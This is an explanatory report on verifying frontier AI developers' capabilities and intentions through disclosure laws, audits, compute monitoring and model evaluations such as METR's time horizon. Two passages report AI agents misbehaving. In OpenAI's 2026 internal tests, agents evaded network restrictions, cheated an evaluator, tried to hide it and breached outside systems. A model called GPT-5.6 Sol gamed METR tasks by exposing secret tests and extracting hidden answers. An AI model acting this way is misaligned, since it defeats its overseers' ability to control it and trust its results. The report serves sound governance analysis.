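# Verifying AI developers' capabilities and intentions through audits, disclosure and compute monitoring

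## What does it mean to verify a developer's capabilities and intentions?

*Frontier developers* are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, along with any state programme working at that level. Verifying a frontier developer means checking its claims about itself against evidence it does not fully control. These include claims about its *capability*, which is what its systems can do, including unreleased ones, and its *intention*, which is what it plans to do with that capability and under what conditions it would change the plan. Competing companies, governments and independent assessors all have reasons to check these claims, but their powers to do so differ widely.

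Competition makes verification urgent because developers have said they would slow down if their rivals did, but none of them can see whether their rivals would. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said of a slower pace that he "would prefer that", but said it was hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin*, their economic model of two firms developing a dangerous technology, with these remarks. They interpret them to mean that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rival does the same.

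According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis made his remark in a separate panel, not in reply to Amodei, when asked about a pause that every company *and country* joined. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the joint session, Amodei's "they" refers to "geopolitical adversaries", not Google. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". So there are two problems, one between companies under a common government and one between states with no government above them. Amodei thinks the company problem is manageable. He may be right, but according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September 2026 that development needed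 to slow. That agreement did not let either man see the other's training runs.

### Resources, capability, conduct and intention

An outsider may want to know what resources a developer has, what its best systems can do, how the developer behaves, and what it will do next. Evidence about one of these is a weaker guide to the next than it seems. For example, suppose a developer called Tarn has rivals that are deciding whether to slow down.

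Suppose an inspector correctly counts 200,000 AI chips in Tarn's data centres. The rivals now know that Tarn *could* carry out a very large training run, but not what the chips are doing. Tarn might be using them to serve customers, train a new model, or run unreleased models on its own research problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computing power a developer spends on running a model can raise its effective capability far beyond what the training figure suggests. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the share of that computing power that goes to internal models than from the chip count. Even with the same split, two companies with identical hardware can differ in algorithms, data and staff.

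Suppose testers find that Tarn's best model completes research tasks that take an expert a week. If it really is Tarn's best model and the testers drew out its full ability, both of which are large assumptions, this is good evidence of how fast Tarn could go. It doesn't show whether Tarn is using the model to build its successor, or with how many copies and how much supervision. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose cover these questions under usage, separately from capability: which tasks the models do, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

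An auditor then spends the spring inside Tarn and confirms that the company has kept a promise to start no training run above an agreed size. The audit shows what Tarn has done, but not what it intends to do. Its records so far would be the same whether it means to keep the promise, is short of electricity until autumn, or is saving up better algorithms for a *breakout*, a secret advance by a party that has promised restraint.

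Finally, suppose the rivals read the board's minutes and find a resolution to hold back until certain safety tests pass. This is probably decent evidence of what the board intended that day, but boards revise plans. The intentions rivals care about most are also conditional, such as what Tarn would do if somebody else resumed at full speed. The board may never have discussed that, in which case there is no settled intention for an inspector to find.

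Evidence of a developer's intentions doesn't establish its capabilities either, since a board that sincerely wants restraint may not know what its own model can do. When evidence about one does bear on the other, it mostly rules things out. For example, if Tarn had no chips and no way to rent any, it could not race, whatever its board wanted.

### Evaluation, verification, audit, disclosure and monitoring

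Different activities produce these kinds of evidence, and their names are easily confused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for training compute. (*Compute* usually means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models.) It defines *evaluation* as any measurement or analysis of AI systems and the organisations that operate them. The word is more commonly used in a narrower sense, for a test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

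If Tarn tests its own model and publishes the score, it has evaluated the model and made a *disclosure*, information that a developer gives to the public or a regulator, by law or by choice. The score may well be accurate, but it is verified only when someone else checks it against evidence outside Tarn's control. That includes confirming that the model tested is the one Tarn says it is.

An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices that draws on non-public information. It proves less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which they judged not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, as of January 2026. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception as well as honest error on any matter of consequence. At the lower levels, they rely heavily on what the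 company supplies, so a developer that set out to mislead could still get a clean audit.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Monitoring* means observing something, such as chip use or a model's outputs, repeatedly or continuously. It addresses that problem, but it usually covers less than an audit does.

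The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes verification between rivals as showing actor A that actor B is following rules both have agreed to, ideally while the most important secrets of both stay secure. The actors may be corporations or countries. Under this description, the rival has to be satisfied as well as the auditor, usually without seeing what the auditor saw. Physical presence does not help much by itself, because a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools.

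An auditor can learn far more about a developer than its rivals can, as a case from November 2026 shows. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report before publication, so competitors could read METR's conclusion but could not retrace the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

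### Who checks whom

A rival firm can't compel a developer to reveal anything, so it has only public information and leaks. If competitors tried to fix this by agreeing to limit development together, they might violate US antitrust law, a problem The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* raises.

The developer's home government is in a much stronger position, but its access to evidence is still limited. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares laws and bills from 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and adds developer registration, but does not protect whistleblowers. On Kwon and Casper's reading, neither law gives the state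 the underlying evaluation data or an independent way to verify the summaries. A proposed federal act would let regulators request code, data and even model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its enforcement applies only once a developer releases a system externally, and officials would already have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because oversight depends on information that regulators could compel only through oversight.

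A state can also sue a developer, which can give it access to documents that no reporting rule covers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A government also has power over foreign developers that want to sell in its market. The European Union requires detailed reports on the most capable models when developers place them on the European market, but for purely internal systems the main document is a high-level safety framework.

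A state has no such powers inside a rival's territory, so it must rely on its intelligence services and whatever inspection rights the rival grants by treaty. Yet the demand for verification may be strongest between rival states because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, countries might refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see their rivals behaving similarly.

Independent bodies can get the most access to a developer but have the least power to compel it. In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily began giving a METR team access like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors the following month. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which will work inside OpenAI for four months, may speak only with staff whom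 OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more welcoming, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, but he judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

| Who checks | What it can compel | What else it can learn | What stays out of reach |
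|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firm | Nothing | Released models, published reports, leaks | Unreleased models, use of compute, board decisions |
| Home government | Risk summaries and incident reports; documents, through the courts | Results of tests that developers agree to | Internal systems it does not know about; under the state laws above, raw evaluation data |
| Rival state | Nothing, unless a treaty grants inspection | Public information, intelligence | The content of computations, without special tools and consent |
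| Independent body | Nothing | With consent: unreleased models, internal data, staff interviews | Whatever the developer withholds |

### Why the public view lags

People without inside access have to work from released models, which are a poor guide to what a developer has. Part of the reason is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. A public release brings user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, but Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of these signals. The internal version may also be stronger than the public one, because employees often work with models that lack the usual refusals and are allowed to run code or launch training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether developers test internal systems as systematically as the ones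 they sell.

Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used the model Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic also published test results for Mythos before releasing it, so internal models are not always secret. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that the gap between internal and public models could widen. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small, and some participants saw the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting as pressures the other way. One described a middle course, in which a developer keeps its strongest model and sells cheaper ones trained on that model's outputs.

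The size of the gap depends on how fast a developer progresses as well as how long it keeps its models private. If a developer releases each model four months after first using it, the public view is four months behind. If it then doubles its pace and keeps the same delay, those four months hide twice as much progress. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though its estimate ranged widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at the public models could still claim that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. He thinks that claim fails when the internal models are included.

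Confidentiality accounts for the rest of the lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes some of the limits on disclosure to the legitimate protection of trade secrets. Anthropic's further reason is that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors. Charnock and colleagues raise a concern specific to races, that if a developer revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. Yet a rival would want to know how the developer divides its compute before deciding whether to slow down. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. That may well be safer, but the rival would then have to rely on somebody else's word.

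### Strategic predictions

A rival ultimately wants verification to support a *strategic prediction*, a forecast of whether another developer or state will race, pace, cheat, sabotage or sign an agreement. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development to a slower, agreed or safer rate. Cheating means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it, and sabotage means damaging a competitor's project. These can overlap. A state can sign an agreement and then cheat, and a company can delay its public releases while racing internally.

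A usable prediction names an act, a date and a condition. "Tarn will start a training run above the agreed size before June if a competitor releases a stronger model" can turn out false, but two rivals would not agree on what would disprove "Tarn is responsible." The condition matters because developers differ in how much their choices depend on their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees little danger relative to its profits from further development continues whatever the other firm does. A firm matches the other's choice to stop or continue only when the danger is high enough.

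METR's report on Anthropic shows that a finding about a developer's research can leave its intentions unclear. Amodei published his call to slow the industry in September, while METR was still assessing Anthropic, and METR later reported that the company had roughly doubled its research pace. A competitor could equally conclude that the call was insincere or that Anthropic is doing what Amodei described in Davos, going fast while others do and waiting for an agreement that it can enforce. The measured pace fits both readings, but they lead to opposite predictions about what Anthropic would do if a rival stopped.

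## What do disclosure rules and published reports reveal?

Rivals, journalists and foreign governments learn much of what they know about a frontier developer from documents the developer writes itself. Developers publish some of these by choice, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now make others compulsory. Legislators wrote these laws to protect the public from catastrophes, so a developer must explain how it handles risks such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. The laws don't require it to say how fast its research is going or what it would do if a competitor slowed down.

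### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied much of its enacted wording, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. The New York details below come from the January 2026 print of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the engrossed, pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The signed acts may differ from these versions in places.

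All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, the usual measure of training compute. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act.

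| Law | What it requires, and who receives it | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public: a safety framework and a report on each released model. State emergency office: summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and critical safety incidents | Framework changes within 30 days; model reports by release; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
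| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with the confidential reports going to an office in the financial regulator, plus an ownership statement | As in California, but the office must agree to any other schedule for summaries, and incidents are due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, with the confidential reports going to the state emergency agency, plus an annual independent audit | Incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028, with a summary and redacted report public within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
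| California SB 813 | Nothing from developers; state-approved verification organisations report their methods and funding changes to the state | State criteria due by 2028 | Loss of state approval |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing from developers; auditors register with the state and give their reports to the company they audit | From 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
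| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission: notice of models above the threshold, technical documents on request, serious incidents; from signatories, a safety framework and model reports. Public: a summary of training content | Notice within two weeks; model reports by market release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definitions leave out some of the developers that a rival might worry about most. A company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so California would not count it as a large developer. It would have to report incidents and publish a bare description of any model it released, but it would not have to provide a safety framework or summaries of internal use, and it would not face civil penalties. The New York and Illinois acts cover only nongovernmental organisations, and California's SB 53 does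 not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### What rivals can read

| Duty | What it mainly reveals | Whether rivals can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Stated plans for tests and safeguards | Yes, with redactions |
| Report on a released model | Capability at release, some conduct | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Conduct, perhaps unreleased capability | No |
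| Incident report | Conduct, sometimes capability | Anonymised totals only |
| Ownership statement | Who controls the developer | At least the list of filers |
| Illinois audit | Conduct, measured against the law and the framework | Summary and redacted report |
| EU notice of a large model | A training run, sometimes before it ends | The Commission publishes a list of models |

Developers usually meet the duty to report on a released model by publishing a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran on it and the risks they found. Under SB 53, which accepts a system card as the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The other required items are mostly information for customers, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The developer does not have to disclose how much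 compute it used, when its own staff began using the model, or what it is training now.

A system card therefore shows a rival only the minimum that the developer could do by a date the developer chose. Even that minimum is hard to measure. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld unfavourable findings. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This will make it easier to compare different developers' summaries, but it doesn't give anyone the underlying results.

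Frameworks reveal more about plans, though only plans for handling dangerous models. A developer must describe the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then apply, and the law requires it to follow the framework. But it may change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rival relying on the old version could learn of the change a month late.

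Developers can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why, so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

Of the disclosures in the table, the European notice comes closest to disclosing future capability. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* cross the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which can be during training or even before it starts. From the notice, a regulator learns early about one large run but learns little about how good the resulting model will be. Frontier developers also cross the threshold so routinely that a regulator could hardly use the notice to tell whether a developer was moving faster than usual.

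### Reports on internal deployment

Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer that gives a new model only to its own researchers has not deployed it, so it does not have to publish a report on the model, however long they use it. Its public framework must still explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The developer must also send the state emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

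The summary might reveal that an unreleased model exists and that the developer thinks it dangerous enough to assess. It doesn't have to include test scores or the usage figures that Charnock and colleagues want regulators to have. Because the requirement refers to "any" assessment, a developer that carried out none would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

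New York's version is somewhat stronger. Its office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule, while a California developer can set its own reasonable schedule and inform the state. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and it can write rules that require further reporting, so it could ask for compute shares or usage figures without a new statute. California restricts the summaries to officials who need to know, and its list of documents that may go to the federal government covers incident reports and employees' disclosures but not these summaries. All three states exempt the summaries from public records laws, so rivals will not see them unless somebody leaks them.

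Incident reports could reveal more about what internal models do, but "critical safety incident" has a narrow definition. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a developer's best model would not by itself count if nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

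Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly. The known damage was to computer systems, so the clauses about death and injury would not apply. The deception clause might, but a lawyer could argue it either way, because OpenAI had designed the tests to elicit hacking but presumably not lying to the evaluator.

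The reporting deadlines are also awkward, because the time limit can't start running while a developer misunderstands what it has found. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois start their 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which could be earlier. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it.

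California will publish annual incident totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, all without naming developers. Because there are so few frontier developers, the totals could reveal slightly more to a rival than legislators intended. A developer could subtract its own incidents to find how many its competitors had, but not which competitor had them.

### Audits required by law

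Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. From 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor a fee that may not depend on the result, and neither may otherwise have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the published documents.

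The audit assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. A clean report would be decent evidence about the developer's conduct over the past year. It wouldn't show how the developer's unreleased models compare with anyone else's, and if the framework requires little, the developer can comply easily. Officials may not see much more than rivals do. Under the engrossed text, the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and redactions still apply when officials ask to see the report. Another clause exempts from public records any unredacted copy the state obtains, so the drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes get one.

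California is building up the auditing profession before requiring anyone to use it. SB 813 sets up a state scheme for approving "independent verification organisations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier version, called them "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a developer goes beyond minimum compliance. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, but an audit may help a developer in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the system was audited to a recognised standard. The audit does not settle the case.

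From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register and meet standards of independence. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The digest mentions no duty to publish the report, so a developer could withhold findings it dislikes from a voluntary audit.

### What developers disclose in practice

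The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to score how much AI companies disclose about their data, compute, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became more secretive. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and it is one of the facts a rival would most like to know. Companies get credit for disclosing information whether or not it is true.

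Companies have a similar record on promises to governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security without disclosing it. Scoring undisclosed security as zero is harsh, but an outsider who gave credit for it would be doing so without even a claim from the company.

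SB 53 changes this somewhat by making it illegal for a large developer to violate its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of such a violation when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, Fortune reported. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

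Both sides could read the same public document and the dispute was about its wording, which is better than having no document. But a developer that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write looser ones, and the penalties are small relative to the money at stake. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, or 3%. Competitors can't sue over violations either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and that California also reserves civil penalties to its attorney general. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts.

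### When silence counts as bad news

According to an economic argument usually called *unraveling*, compulsory disclosure should often be unnecessary. If a firm could prove good news and doesn't, outsiders should infer that it has none. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981.

Three hypothetical developers, Tarn, Holm and Fell, have each run the same safety test. Everybody knows the scores are 90, 60 and 30, where higher is safer, but outsiders don't know which firm got which score. Each firm wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, and can publish its true score at no cost but cannot fake one.

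If nobody publishes, outsiders expect a score of 60 from every firm, the average of the three. Tarn scored 90, so it publishes. Outsiders now know that the other two firms scored 60 and 30, and expect 45 from each. Holm scored 60, so it publishes too. Only Fell is left, so outsiders know that it scored 30 even if it doesn't publish.

This works badly for frontier developers because they seldom meet the conditions. If it worked, a rival could interpret a missing test result almost as easily as a published one.

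First, disclosure can hurt the firm that discloses. Suppose that publishing a score reveals how the test works, which helps competitors and sets the firm back by the equivalent of 20 points. Tarn still publishes, since 90 minus 20 leaves 70. Holm stays quiet, because publishing would leave it with 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent. Outsiders can then no longer tell Holm from Fell. If the loss were 50 points, Tarn would stay silent too, and outsiders would learn nothing about any of the three. Similarly, a detailed account of how a developer protects its weights would help a thief, so silence about security is weak evidence that the protection is poor.

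One response is to ask for facts that developers can reveal with less risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish who can stop a training run, what would trigger the decision, and whether it would hold if competitors continued. They want a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the developer has used or tested under observation, or an admission that it has done neither. They argue that this exposes governance arrangements and not capabilities. That seems mostly right, although they also want developers to publish how long they take to build a system compared with how long they take to check it, and a rival could learn something about a developer's pace from the building time. Their question about competitors is closer to what rivals need to know than anything in the statutes. Its answer is also the hardest to check, because a tested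 stop shows that somebody can halt a run but is little evidence of whether they would while a rival pulled ahead.

The argument also depends on firms being unable to lie. If nobody can check, Fell and Holm can both claim 90, so outsiders learn nothing from the claim and go back to expecting 60 from everyone. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But if looking like a 60 instead of a 30 is worth $50 million in contracts to Fell, a single $1 million fine won't deter it even if exposure is certain, though the damage to its reputation might. Exposure would probably depend on an insider, and SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who knew a published claim was false would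 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Outsiders may also not know whether a firm ran the test. Suppose each firm is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30, and there is an even chance that it has never been tested. Of six such firms, on average, three are untested, one scores 90, one scores 60 and one scores 30. The firms with 90 and 60 publish. That leaves four silent firms, three untested with an expected score of 60 and one withholding a 30, for an average of 52.5. Outsiders cannot tell the firm with a 30 from the untested firms, so if it stays silent they will expect its score to be 52.5. A developer that commissions a voluntary audit under California's scheme and withholds the result is in the same position.

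Unraveling is also harder to apply to capability, because audiences don't all prefer the same result. In the example, every audience prefers a higher score, but a developer with a powerful unreleased model may want investors to know about it and regulators not to. It may want rivals to think it is too far ahead to catch, or it may fear that this would make them speed up. If the developer says nothing, a rival could suppose that it has fallen behind or that it has something worth hiding, and unraveling offers no way to choose between these explanations.

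Disclosure rules can partly fix this problem. If a developer's framework names a test and promises to run it on every new model, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the result when it releases the model, so it can't plausibly claim that it never ran the test. Leaving out the result would then be close to admitting that it was bad. The public can't spot missing results for unreleased models, because it doesn't know how many of those models exist.

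## What can tests of a model establish about its developer's capabilities?

A rival that distrusts a developer's published scores can sometimes run its own tests. Governments now regularly test foreign models, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's. A good test can show that a developer has a system with a certain ability, but showing that the developer lacks an ability is much harder, and that is often what a rival wants to know before it slows down.

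### From a test to a claim

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) examined, among other things, whether the model could attack a company's computer network by itself.

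Testers first need tasks that stand in for the ability. Here they used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results can only support a claim about weakly defended networks.

Testers next try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. They choose the instructions, the tools, the software that lets the model run commands (the *scaffold*), and how long the model may work. In each attempt, Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Testers also try to switch off safeguards, because a model that refuses a task fails it regardless of its ability.

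Evaluators score a model's attempts at a task and compare the result with human work. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

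### Why failure proves less than success

One complete attack was enough to show that the model could carry it out, even if unreliably, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 dependent steps by luck. The strongest US models finished the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Kimi K3's failures are harder to interpret. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, a model with a true success rate of 7% would have only about a 5% chance of failing them all. So Kimi K3's rate is probably below 7% with the prompts, tools and budget that the testers gave it, but it might be higher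 with a better setup.

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and small details of elicitation can change it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt its developer had published. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level in a set format. A tester who missed this prompt would have underestimated the model. Developers usually know more of these techniques than outsiders do, so a rival's tests will tend to underestimate a model's capabilities.

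Successes can mislead too, though in fewer ways. A model may have seen the answers in training, which testers can guard against by keeping some tasks secret. It may also have found a way to pass without doing the task, which has become a serious problem for the best-known measure of AI capability.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work (METR, 2026).

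METR (2026) explained the calculation in a March post on its modelling assumptions. METR times people on each task and averages the successful attempts, or has a researcher estimate the time if nobody has completed it. The model then tries each task, usually eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data.

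The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If two models have the same headline 50% horizon of eight hours, one with a β of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, while one with a β of 0.5 reaches that reliability only on half-hour tasks. A developer would get much more unsupervised work out of the first model.

The number also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently, such as which tasks to include. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The figure drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it keeps private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of the public tasks happened to suit the model.

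If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon would have fallen to about nine hours. Its occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. Most such changes stay within METR's published intervals, but only because those intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were using just 14 samples to compare the US with China and open models with closed ones. Even the enlarged set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,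 warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than it had caught any public model tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions, and this code revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored these cheating attempts.

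| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A hypothetical case with one task shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task eight times. It succeeds three times and fails once without cheating, and it cheats in the other four attempts. Assume β is 1, so the horizon is the task length multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. If cheating counts as failure, the ratio is 3 to 5 and the horizon is 12 hours. If the cheating attempts are discarded, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the horizon is 60 hours. If cheating counts as success, the ratio is 7 to 1 and the horizon is 140 hours. In Sol's case, discarding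 the cheating attempts also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why that interval is so wide.

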